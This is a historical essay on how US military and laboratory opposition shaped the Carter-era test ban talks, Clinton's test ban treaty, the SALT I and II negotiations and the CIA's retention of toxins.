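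On 1 May Jerome Kahan of the State Department suggested a compromise treaty that would last about five years and allow no exceptions. It would probably expire before the warheads developed problems. The British had also proposed a fixed term. When senior officials met the next day, everyone but the Joint Chiefs could support a fixed term, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting. General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, cited the laboratory directors, who had said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the warheads without tests. He then acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a permanent treaty, and the White House agreed to ask them about a temporary one.

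On 20 May Carter ordered his negotiators to seek a five-year treaty. He refused to allow explosions in the kiloton range. He told them he intended to resume tests for safety and reliability after the treaty expired, unless a maintenance programme had made them unnecessary. The Soviet delegation welcomed the fixed term, which was close to what Brezhnev had proposed, and lengthened the suspension of peaceful explosions it was offering from three years to five.

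Carter's opponents at home wanted more. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* of 12 June records James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, arguing that if Carter would not permit kiloton tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. On 6 July the Chiefs and Kerr said they could accept three years, and by 11 July Carter had agreed.

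The new terms appear in an undated *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, on which Carter wrote "ok". The treaty would lapse after three years. When he sent it to the Senate, Carter would announce that he intended to resume testing unless studies and a vigorous maintenance programme showed this was unnecessary. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had argued in May for a planned resumption. He thought it would help the laboratories keep their staff and be better received in Congress. It also meant that anyone who wanted the ban to continue would have to argue for extending it.

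The draft also allowed experiments with a nuclear yield of less than 100 pounds of TNT. Kerr and the Chiefs had wanted three to five kilotons, which is 60,000 to 100,000 times as much. Officials on both sides agreed that even tiny experiments would help hold the laboratories together. Larger ones would have lost Carter support abroad. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, was willing to join a ban that treated all countries alike, but warned Carter that a treaty permitting kiloton tests would "open the flood gates for proliferation".

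### Whether warheads need testing

In the 1950s, opponents of a test ban had mostly argued that the Soviets would cheat. By 1978 they were arguing more about whether American warheads would still work without testing. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, lists this change of emphasis among the reasons for the Carter administration's "cold feet".

Brown set out the reliability argument early in 1978 in *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*. The laboratories tested each new design many times. They then inspected stockpiled warheads for faults, and ran a nuclear test when they could not otherwise understand a fault or be sure of a repair. They replaced each type of warhead with a newly tested design well before it wore out. Under a complete ban, they could still inspect warheads but could no longer test repairs or new designs.

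The greatest worry was the primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Chemical explosives crush a core of plutonium until it begins to fission. A small amount of deuterium and tritium gas inside the core then fuses, releasing neutrons that cause much more fission, a process called boosting. The primary must produce enough energy to ignite the larger second stage. If ageing materials or a small manufacturing change weakens the boost, the second stage may not ignite, leaving the weapon with only a fraction of its intended yield. American designers had made their warheads as light as possible, which left little margin for error. Soviet missiles could lift more, so Soviet designers could fall back on heavier, simpler warheads.

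Brown expected confidence in the stockpile to stay high at first, then decline at an accelerating rate. The laboratories might be unable to replace old warheads with exact copies, because they could not reproduce every material and process, and modern environmental and safety rules might forbid some. Experienced designers would also leave or lose their judgement. Weapons scientists later said this could take as little as three to five years, citing the moratorium of 1958–1961. But Brown admitted that nobody knew how to quantify the decline.

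In June 1978 Schlesinger arranged for the two laboratory directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, to put their case to Carter in person. The meeting lasted almost two hours. In *The View from San Diego*, an interview with Mulkin from the early Reagan years, Agnew said he had no doubt they had "turned Carter around", because they had made so many enemies on the other side. That is thin evidence that they changed Carter's mind. He had already given up the permanent ban in May, and he went on seeking a treaty after the meeting. The directors may have helped to persuade him to cut the ban's proposed length from five years to three, but the Joint Chiefs were pressing for the same cut.

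The written case sent to the White House was milder. Schlesinger forwarded the directors' views on a three-year ban with his own summary, the *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*. He wrote that safety and reliability would suffer, but "the expectation is that this penalty would be limited", and that the probability of a defect in an important weapon was low. Much of the memorandum is about staff. Good designers would be hard to keep even for three years, so the government had to show that it was determined to resume testing and provide the money to do so. This is consistent with the directors' warning about a permanent ban, but suggests that in the short run they were at least as worried about losing people as about faulty warheads.

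In August three veterans of the weapons programme wrote to Carter to dispute the need for nuclear tests. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that the laboratories had kept the stockpile reliable almost entirely by taking warheads apart, inspecting them and testing their non-nuclear components. The laboratories could have any deteriorated part remade to its original specification. In June Vance had asked why, if nuclear tests were so critical to reliability, the laboratories did not routinely test weapons from the stockpile.

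In his memorandum, Brown agreed with the veterans that the laboratories found faults mainly by inspection. The disagreement was over whether a factory could copy an old part closely enough. Some of the opponents' case had little to do with ageing. Brown and the Chiefs said that without tests they could not be confident of adapting existing warheads to new missiles. They were right, and remanufacture would not have helped, but this was an argument for continuing to develop the arsenal. A president who wanted to stop the arms race might well have considered this limit on new weapons a benefit of the treaty.

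### Why Carter could not easily overrule the directors

Carter had worked on nuclear propulsion as a naval officer, so he was better equipped than most presidents to follow the argument, but he still could not settle it himself. The design and test records were secret, and almost everyone who understood them worked at the laboratories or had retired from them. When the Chiefs cited the directors in May, the White House found no better way to check the claim than to ask the directors again. Secrecy had also protected the Air Force's mistaken count of Soviet earthquakes in the 1950s, but seismologists elsewhere had their own instruments, whereas nobody outside the weapons programme had warheads to take apart.

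Overruling the directors would also have been politically risky, because senators could ask them what they thought. Both had testified at Senate hearings in 1977. If Carter said the weapons would work and the people who designed them were unsure, a senator could safely side with the designers. The directors therefore had superior knowledge and support in Congress, the two sources of power that Bendor and Hammond identified.

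Carter found a partial remedy in 1979. He had approved extra tests to check the reliability of the stockpile, warning Brzezinski, "Do not subvert CTB" (the comprehensive test ban). According to Leonard, Energy Department officials tried to use the programme to speed up work on new weapons, but a panel under Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, stopped them. The panel could judge the purpose of each proposed test, but it would have needed the laboratories' data to answer the much harder question of whether an untested warhead would work in 20 years.

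### The missed chance of September 1978

On 2 September 1978 Vance and Warnke told Carter that the negotiators could finish the treaty that month. They proposed showing the text to allies and to India, but not submitting it to the Senate until the SALT II arms treaty had been approved there. Brown, Schlesinger and Brzezinski objected that a finished text would start a fight in Congress and hurt SALT II. Carter largely agreed. On 25 September he authorised his negotiators to propose a three-year treaty and to accept ten seismic stations instead of fifteen. But he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon agreed to finish SALT II first.

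In November the Soviet delegation accepted ten stations but would not commit to such elaborate verification if the United States planned to resume testing after three years. Neidle thought the Soviets suspected the Americans of wanting to learn how to monitor Soviet tests and then start testing again. According to the State Department record, Vance's side had warned in May that the United States might not get the stations if the ban lasted only three years. Since Brezhnev had proposed three years, the planned resumption probably did more damage than the short term. Both were concessions to the Energy Department and the military.

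Writing in the 1980s, Neidle and the historian Raymond Garthoff emphasised the role of the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs. According to Leonard's summary of their accounts, Carter changed the treaty's duration and verification terms to win these opponents over, and each change delayed the talks because the Soviets had to consider a new position. Neidle had spent three years negotiating the treaty and was hardly a neutral judge of the people who had obstructed it. But Leonard, who used more than 75 documents that earlier historians lacked, also concludes that Carter made the changes to win over the agencies.

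Leonard sometimes overstates this argument. He accuses Kerr of inventing a new condition in August, when Kerr told Congress that the Energy Department would support a three-year ban if testing resumed automatically afterwards. But the department had been arguing for a planned resumption since at least 2 May. Leonard also gives two different explanations of why the treaty failed in 1978. In his introduction he blames the agencies' opposition, but in his account of that September he blames Carter's decision to put SALT II first.

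Carter's decision to put SALT II first better explains the delay, though internal opposition contributed to that decision. His communications director, Jerry Rafshoon, had warned him in July that the test ban was more vulnerable than SALT II and that he would face "divided voices in your administration". Either treaty would fail if more than 33 senators voted against it. Carter did not think he could risk Senate support on a test ban that his own generals and bomb designers might criticise, and he decided that SALT mattered more. He could still have finished the text and held it back, as Vance and Warnke proposed. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote that Carter "looked around his own government and pulled back".

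In September 1978, Vance and Warnke described the Soviets as eager to finish, so relations with Moscow do not explain the delay at that point. The two men may have been too optimistic, since they wanted the treaty themselves and the verification terms were still open. In June, Schlesinger had expected the treaty to take another 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

Carter still wanted a test ban in June 1979. Shortly before signing SALT II, he handed Brezhnev a note calling for one "with or without Britain", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The British had become an obstacle by then because the Soviets wanted ten seismic stations on British territory and the new prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, would accept only one. American opponents of the treaty encouraged the doubts she already had about it. General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander, told her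 that British participation would be "naïve and dangerous". Herbert York, who led the American delegation, later wrote that Kerr had also worked with opponents in the British defence ministry.

Carter had also acted against his own treaty, without any agency forcing him to. In January 1979 he secretly offered to help China move its nuclear tests underground, apparently without consulting the State Department. He wanted to end the fallout from Chinese atmospheric tests, but Vance later told him that the offer was inconsistent with seeking a test ban.

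After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, York considered the treaty lost. Ronald Reagan made a full ban a distant goal, and the White House's *U.S. Nuclear Testing Limitations Policy* (1982) called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent". The agencies' opposition explains why Carter narrowed the treaty and partly explains why he postponed it. Thatcher and the invasion of Afghanistan then prevented the postponed treaty from being concluded.

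### Clinton's bargain with the laboratories

In 1995, three years after the last American nuclear test, Bill Clinton decided to seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, and he attached safeguards, as the Joint Chiefs had in 1963. The most expensive was stockpile stewardship, a programme that checked the condition of warheads through inspection, laboratory experiments and computer simulation instead of nuclear tests. The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it, and the laboratories received powerful new computers and a giant laser for fusion experiments. The laboratory directors would report on the stockpile each year. Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

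The programme was a side payment that also addressed the objection. Schlesinger had worried in 1978 that weapons scientists would leave. The programme gave them a reason to stay and produced new evidence on how warheads age. But it also gave the directors more power, because their judgement could now formally lead the United States to withdraw from the treaty.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent, sent questions about it to the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos, whose replies appear in *Senate Hearing 105-267* (U.S. Senate, 1997). *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) describes the laboratories' support as lukewarm at best.

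In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. It needed a two-thirds majority to pass, and it failed even though the Joint Chiefs supported it this time. The directors' caution helped the opponents but probably did not decide the result. Republicans controlled the Senate, conservatives led by Jesse Helms forced a vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty, and senators still disagreed about verification. The laboratories kept the stewardship programme after the treaty was defeated.

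## The SALT agreements, 1969–1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced the first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I, in Moscow. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it.

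SALT I had two parts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles) for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600 and 740. Both countries could add submarine launchers up to a higher ceiling.

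The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers, the number of warheads on each missile or their accuracy, and both sides could replace old missiles with better ones. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from a 1969 warning about such gaps by Gerard Smith, who led both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation. Smith said that leaving some weapons out would only move the arms race to those weapons, and that "you might fool yourself that you have accomplished something."

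### Several warheads on one missile

The most important weapon that SALT I left out was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each to a different target, so a country can multiply its warheads without building new launchers. The American Minuteman III carried three. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated the number of warheads on the 1,710 missiles that the United States could keep at about 5,900. The number of deployed American strategic warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, even though SALT limited launchers for most of that time.

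MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile. An attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it cannot end up with more missiles than its enemy. With three warheads per missile, it could aim a warhead at every enemy silo using only 334 missiles, and would have 666 left.

A large number of accurate warheads would destroy most of the other side's missiles in their silos. A June 1969 memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed a scenario in which 400 large Soviet SS-9 missiles carried eight warheads each. That would be 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. If each warhead had, say, an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, one warhead per silo would leave about 300 Minutemen, and three per silo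 would leave about 27 (1,000 × 0.3³).

The main American argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. A strict limit on missile defences would remove much of the case for MIRVs, so officials who wanted MIRVs had reason to oppose it.

A MIRV ban also had to come early. Satellites and radar could observe tests in which a missile released several warheads, so each side could check that the other was not testing. But once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968 and finished in the summer of 1970.

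### The Johnson administration's proposal

Lyndon Johnson had approved the MIRV programme in January 1965. The Joint Chiefs wanted it to go faster, while the State Department and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara expected the Soviets to copy it. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new weapon, which would have stopped MIRVs without naming them. The Chiefs insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspections, although the evidence suggested that satellites could verify it.

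When the Soviets agreed to talks in the summer of 1968, the US government needed a proposal that the Joint Chiefs would accept. Morton Halperin, who later wrote a book on bureaucratic politics, led the group that drafted it. *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework* (Rosati, 1981) explains in its notes how Halperin's group came to do the work. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was formally in charge of the proposal, but the Pentagon regarded it as the "super-dove" agency. McNamara had left the Pentagon, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, could not manage the Chiefs without him.

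The Chiefs approved the proposal that August. Rosati cites John Newhouse, who wrote an early history of the talks, as believing that they did so on condition that it exclude both a MIRV ban and a limit on missile defences. If so, the Chiefs had narrowed the American offer before the Soviets saw it.

Kieninger partly confirms this. Johnson and Rusk seemed willing to ban MIRVs, but thought that saying so would provoke outright resistance from the military. However, the delegation's instructions did not explicitly allow MIRVs either, and required it to refer any Soviet proposal to halt them to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, believed that Johnson and Rusk would have gone on to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences. They may therefore have been postponing a fight with the Chiefs rather than conceding it. This was never tested,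 because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that month and the talks did not begin.

### Kissinger's Verification Panel

Nixon gave Kissinger much more control over the agencies. Kissinger chaired the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and his own staff. A working group prepared options for the panel to debate, and Kissinger's staff then drafted the negotiators' instructions for Nixon to approve. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, credits the panel with giving Kissinger significant leverage.

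In March 1970, with the next round of talks weeks away, Kissinger asked Garthoff to consult the agencies and write up four options. Garthoff produced 82 pages in three days. The Joint Chiefs' option allowed MIRVs and a nationwide missile defence. The Pentagon's option allowed MIRVs, cut the number of offensive missiles and confined missile defences to the two capitals. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban MIRVs and either ban missile defences or confine them to the capitals. The fourth option allowed MIRVs and missile defences around the capitals.

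Kissinger later compared the National Security Council meeting on these options to a Kabuki play, because each department used the same facts to reach a different conclusion. Before the meeting, he had advised Nixon not to decide at it. Nixon first leaned towards the Pentagon's option, then grew bored and left the choice to Kissinger.

### Who opposed a MIRV ban?

In the spring of 1969 Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing their land-based launchers and giving up MIRVs and missile defences. Two members of Kissinger's staff came to support the idea. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, acknowledged in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest but turned against it in September, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough. The Joint Chiefs objected that even a pause in testing meant trusting "an unpredictable adversary".

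Smith wrote in his memoirs that "we had not been willing seriously to negotiate for a MIRV ban", and Miller reports that Smith believed this was largely because the military had no interest in one. Miller himself argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban at least partly because they would have had to give up too much to win over Laird and the Chiefs.

But Nixon and Kissinger themselves did not want a ban on MIRVs. Kieninger quotes a telephone call of October 1969 in which Nixon described MIRVs as the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Nixon forbade Smith to present his proposal to the Soviets and did not even let the delegation in Helsinki ask for their views on MIRVs.

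In April 1970 the United States offered to ban MIRVs. The Senate had just voted 72 to 6 for a resolution to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons, and Nixon wanted to placate Congress. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the offer to fail. It required on-site inspections, which the Soviets were sure to refuse, and banned testing and deployment but not production. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so they could have kept making MIRVs while the Soviets could not develop any. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections, which would have let them catch up.

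John McCloy, who chaired a committee that advised Nixon on arms control, complained that the inspection demand made the American offer look unreasonable. His committee and Kissinger's science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

In a memo to Nixon on 13 July 1970, Kissinger predicted that if an agreement limited Soviet missile defences, "we would run into increasing pressure to curtail or terminate our MIRV programs" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT*, Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He seems to have regarded this pressure as a drawback of the agreement. One sentence in a list of likely effects is weak evidence of what he wanted, but it is consistent with Nixon's telephone call. The prediction was wrong, since the treaty limited missile defences and the MIRV programme continued.

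Laird's brief support for a ban in 1969 offers a rough test of the two explanations. The United States had flown only seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman by that June. A president who wanted a ban but feared the Pentagon would have had good reason to use the defence secretary's support while he had it, but Nixon did not. Smith was right that the Chiefs opposed a ban. They might have defeated one in the Senate, but they never had to, because the president agreed with them. Whether the Soviets would have accepted a ban is unknown. Kissinger blamed them in his memoirs for preventing serious discussion, but the United States never made them a serious offer.

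At least some of the Pentagon's opposition to a MIRV ban went beyond defending a weapon. Paul Nitze, the defence secretary's representative on the delegation, supported a ban in 1969 but had changed his mind by March 1970. According to the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press), one reason was that the United States had come to rely more on MIRVs. Another was that a Soviet delegate had explained to him how easily a country could replace MIRVs with single warheads just before inspectors arrived.

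### The back channel

While Smith's delegation negotiated in public, Kissinger negotiated privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, through a back channel that bypassed the agencies. On 9 January 1971 he told Dobrynin that the United States would accept a treaty on missile defences if the Soviets stopped building new land-based launchers and kept negotiating on offensive weapons. William Rogers, the secretary of state, did not know about the offer, and neither did Laird or Smith. By late April the Soviets had accepted the basic terms, and Nixon announced a breakthrough on 20 May.

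Nixon worried that his own officials would resign when they learned of the deal he had made in secret. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses his secret recordings to describe how they reacted when he and Kissinger told them, the day before the announcement. Rogers said little but was clearly upset. By Kissinger's account, Smith took the news well. Laird warned that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get money from Congress for new strategic weapons, especially missile defences. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was pleased that Nixon had not accepted a treaty on missile defences alone. Laird and Moorer may have minded the secrecy less because the deal did not limit MIRVs.

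Kissinger used this back channel to get a weaker limit on missile defences than Smith wanted, though a leader might also use one to get a stronger agreement than the agencies would allow. In January 1971 Smith suggested seeking a complete ban on missile defences. Two days later Kissinger told Dobrynin that the Soviets could keep their defences around Moscow if the United States could build three sites to protect its missiles. In July the head of the Soviet delegation asked about a complete ban, and Nixon again refused to propose one.

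The secrecy also gave the Soviets an advantage, because their negotiators knew about both sets of talks and Smith's delegation knew about only one. Kissinger and Nixon were angry when the Soviets formally proposed something in Vienna that Kissinger had already rejected in private. Krepon, writing on Arms Control Wonk, concludes that the deception did not produce better terms and contributed to a backlash against SALT within two years.

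Rosati used SALT I to test the theory of bureaucratic politics. Supporters of the theory had relied mainly on defence cases, so he chose one too. To give the theory some latitude, he left out its claim that an official's position depends on which agency he works for. Even so, the theory often failed to fit SALT I. Bargaining among agencies was less common than the theory assumes, and it did not always end in compromise. The theory also did not account for the circumstances of each decision or the people who made it. It fit the Nixon years worse than the Johnson years. Johnson wanted a proposal that every agency could support, whereas Nixon and Kissinger let the agencies argue and then settled the main terms without them.

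The Chiefs still had some power over Nixon. On 31 March 1972 he asked Kissinger whether the White House wanted submarine missiles in the agreement. "Frankly, I don't think we do," Kissinger replied, but he did not see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs. The final agreement included the missiles, so in this case military pressure widened it. The Chiefs probably wanted the limit because the Soviets were building missile submarines quickly and it would constrain them more.

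### What Laird and the Chiefs got in return

Laird told Congress in June 1972 that he could support SALT I only if Congress also funded new strategic weapons, above all the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Joint Chiefs asked for assurances much like those they had obtained for the 1963 test ban: good intelligence on Soviet forces, modernisation of the weapons that the agreements allowed, and vigorous research. According to the Department of Defense history, the Chiefs' agreement to the SALT process also depended on continued work on new offensive weapons.

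These were side payments, but Nixon conceded little by making them because he wanted the weapons too. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," he had told Laird and the Chiefs in August 1971. In effect, he and his military critics agreed to spend more on the kinds of weapons that SALT I did not restrict.

Officials also hoped to trade the new weapons for Soviet concessions in SALT II, the talks on a permanent treaty. That could work only if the United States was prepared to give the weapons up. In September 1973 two of Kissinger's aides complained that the agencies had yet to admit that the United States would have to limit some of the weapons it was developing. The Pentagon had helped to draft options under which the Soviets would have to stop at least one new missile programme and the United States would have to do almost nothing.

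By then the Soviets were testing their own MIRVs, and Kissinger had changed his mind about them. In May 1973 he offered Brezhnev a freeze that would have left the United States with about 350 land-based missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none. Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

The Pentagon disliked this proposal as well. The Joint Chiefs and William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, wanted the Soviets to accept equal numbers of launchers before any limit on MIRVs. Kissinger complained to Nixon and drafted a memo for him to sign, with instructions for the Chiefs to follow the administration's position. The Chiefs restated their position within days.

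### Senator Jackson and the Chiefs' delegate

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, objected that SALT I allowed the Soviets more launchers than the United States. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, he added an amendment opposing any future treaty that left the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the White House was anxious to keep his support.

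According to the Department of Defense history, Nixon let Senator Henry Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the SALT II delegation. Jackson picked Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who replaced General Royal Allison. According to the Cornell University Press biography, the Chiefs removed Allison because they doubted his firmness. The two accounts could both be true if the Chiefs wanted Allison out and Jackson chose his successor. Gerard Smith also left, and the White House purged the agency he had led, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

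Jackson's influence over the appointment makes it harder to separate military from congressional opposition. When Rowny objected to a proposal, he might have been speaking for the Chiefs, for Jackson or for both. He retired in 1979 and campaigned against SALT II.

### The Soviet military and Brezhnev

The Soviet military kept information about its weapons from Soviet diplomats, so the Americans often supplied the figures for both sides. During SALT I, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation, reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss the details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Without this information, the diplomats could hardly challenge the generals about which weapons the country could safely give up.

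It is harder to tell how much the generals constrained Brezhnev. In the spring of 1971, Nixon concluded that the Soviet military was resisting arms control and that civilian leaders wanted it for economic reasons. But Garrity and Mahan show that he was mostly guessing while he waited for Dobrynin to return from Moscow.

In November 1974 Brezhnev met Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, in Vladivostok. They agreed to limit each country to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with MIRVs on up to 1,320 of the missiles. Brezhnev also dropped his demand for compensation for American nuclear forces based around the Soviet Union, chiefly in Europe. When Carter proposed different terms in 1977, the Soviets said privately that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" for the Vladivostok accord and could not easily abandon it. Miller treats this as suggestive, but the claim was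 also convenient for the Soviets, because a leader who seems to have no room to manoeuvre at home is harder to press for concessions.

In August 1975 Dobrynin told Kissinger that the Soviet leaders had wanted to propose large cuts in military spending at the next Party Congress. American plans for cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar, would force them to ask for increases instead, he said. If Dobrynin was telling the truth, an American weapons programme was weakening the case for restraint in Moscow.

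### The Backfire bomber

The Vladivostok accord did not settle whether a new Soviet bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, counted towards the 2,400 limit. It was smaller than the bombers each side had built to attack the other's homeland. The Soviets said it was for targets in Europe and at sea. American analysts agreed that these were its main targets, but most thought it had just enough range to reach the United States on a one-way flight at high altitude and land in a third country. The CIA estimated a much shorter range than the Pentagon's intelligence agency did.

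Croker, an Air Force colonel on a State Department course, traced the dispute from 1973 to 1979 in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. Nitze first tried to raise the Backfire in 1973, but Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber, but he let the delegation include it after Jackson's office objected.

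James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, told the chief negotiator that the attempt would probably come to nothing, "but try it anyway". Croker says Schlesinger considered the Backfire a heavy bomber. According to the Department of Defense history, he saw it as a political problem and would have exempted 375 Backfires in exchange for exempting some American bombers and cruise missiles. He may have held both views, since he could have thought the Backfire belonged in the treaty without thinking it worth losing the treaty over.

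Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November 1975, partly because they could not work together. But the new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, held similar views on nuclear weapons. In January 1976 Ford chose a proposal that the Pentagon favoured. It counted the Backfire and limited cruise missiles on bombers and surface ships. The Soviets had already refused to count the Backfire, so Kissinger, who was about to visit Moscow, thought the proposal was hopeless.

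In Moscow, Kissinger suggested separate limits on the Backfire in return for limits on ship-based cruise missiles. Ford asked Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how many such missiles each ship could carry. Holloway replied that the Navy had no programme to put them on surface ships, and that the Pentagon had included them in its own proposal to "help kill" the idea. The Navy had not told Ford that it was using an arms control proposal to get rid of a weapon it didn't want. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford said.

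In February Rumsfeld persuaded a reluctant Ford to propose leaving the Backfire and cruise missiles for later talks. Brezhnev rejected this in March, and the negotiations stalled for the rest of Ford's term. The Department of Defense history concludes that the department "had at least ensured that no agreement contrary to its positions was concluded".

This is better evidence of blocking than anything in the MIRV dispute, because Ford wanted an agreement and had told his advisers that having none was the worst possibility. But the Soviets' refusal to count the Backfire and Ronald Reagan's challenge to Ford for the Republican nomination also stood in the way. Croker reports that Ford reluctantly decided he could not get a SALT agreement in an election year. Ford could have overruled Rumsfeld, but a public quarrel with the Pentagon over a treaty with Moscow would probably have helped Reagan.

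The agencies' positions had shifted by the late 1970s, as Croker describes:

| Agency | Should the treaty count the Backfire? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | No, but limit it separately | The Soviets would never agree, and cruise missiles mattered more |
| State Department | No, but limit production | It was mainly a medium bomber, and counting it would reopen the dispute over American aircraft in Europe |
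| CIA | No policy role | It could just reach the United States, but its main targets were in Europe and at sea |
| National Security Council staff | No | The Soviets were clearly deploying it for regional use |
| Defence secretary's office | Yes under Schlesinger and Rumsfeld; only without reopening the dispute over American aircraft under Brown | Brown cared more about protecting American cruise missiles |
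| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | It could reach the United States |

The position of the defence secretary's office depended partly on who ran it. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought the Soviets would never give way on the Backfire bomber and did not want to lose a treaty over it. That left the Joint Chiefs as the only agency still taking a hard line.

General David Jones, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1978, argued that the United States should either count the Soviet Backfire bomber towards the treaty's limits or be free to strengthen its air defences against it. Stronger air defences would have been very expensive. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, suggested building an American equivalent of the Backfire instead. Carter liked the idea, but Jones publicly rejected it. His refusal of a new bomber shows that the Chiefs were not simply holding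 out for more equipment, though they may have feared that the bomber would take money from programmes they preferred.

Carter did not get the Backfire counted, but he wanted a written Soviet promise to limit its range and production. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev promised not to increase production, but his foreign minister would not confirm the current rate. Carter protested angrily, and Brezhnev confirmed that it was 30 a year. The Chiefs considered this the most important restriction the United States had obtained on the bomber.

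Opponents of SALT II in the Senate often objected to its handling of the Backfire bomber, and the Joint Chiefs' advice to count the bomber under the treaty's limits was on record there. Miller attributes the treaty's failure to strong domestic opposition. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made approval even less likely.

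## The CIA's toxins and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Opponents of the test ban and the SALT treaties acted mostly before a treaty took effect, but in two cases involving biological weapons, the failure came afterwards. In the United States, a few CIA chemists kept a small stock of poison that Richard Nixon had ordered destroyed. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly building the world's largest programme to make them.

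### Nixon's two announcements

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the American stock. There is little sign that he privately doubted the decision. According to the National Security Archive, he wanted favourable publicity and a reputation as a peacemaker, and the next day he had Henry Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done it. Nixon therefore had no obvious reason to hide half an ounce of a weapon he wanted credit for giving up.

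But the decision left the status of toxins unclear. Kissinger's instructions to the agencies, which appear in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, separated chemical from biological weapons. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs. Toxins fitted neither category well, because living things produce them but they are not alive. After officials from several agencies had studied the question, the White House announced on 14 February 1970 that Nixon had ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons, and of all toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. The order covered toxins made by organisms and by chemical processes. Six days later Kissinger sent a memorandum on the new policy to the heads of the agencies, including Richard Helms, the director of the CIA.

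### How the chemists kept the toxin

From 1952 the CIA paid the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop and store poisons for covert operations. A Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings on the project in September 1975. According to the published testimony, *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the project cost about $3 million over 18 years, and by the late 1960s it did little except maintain the stock. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about it.

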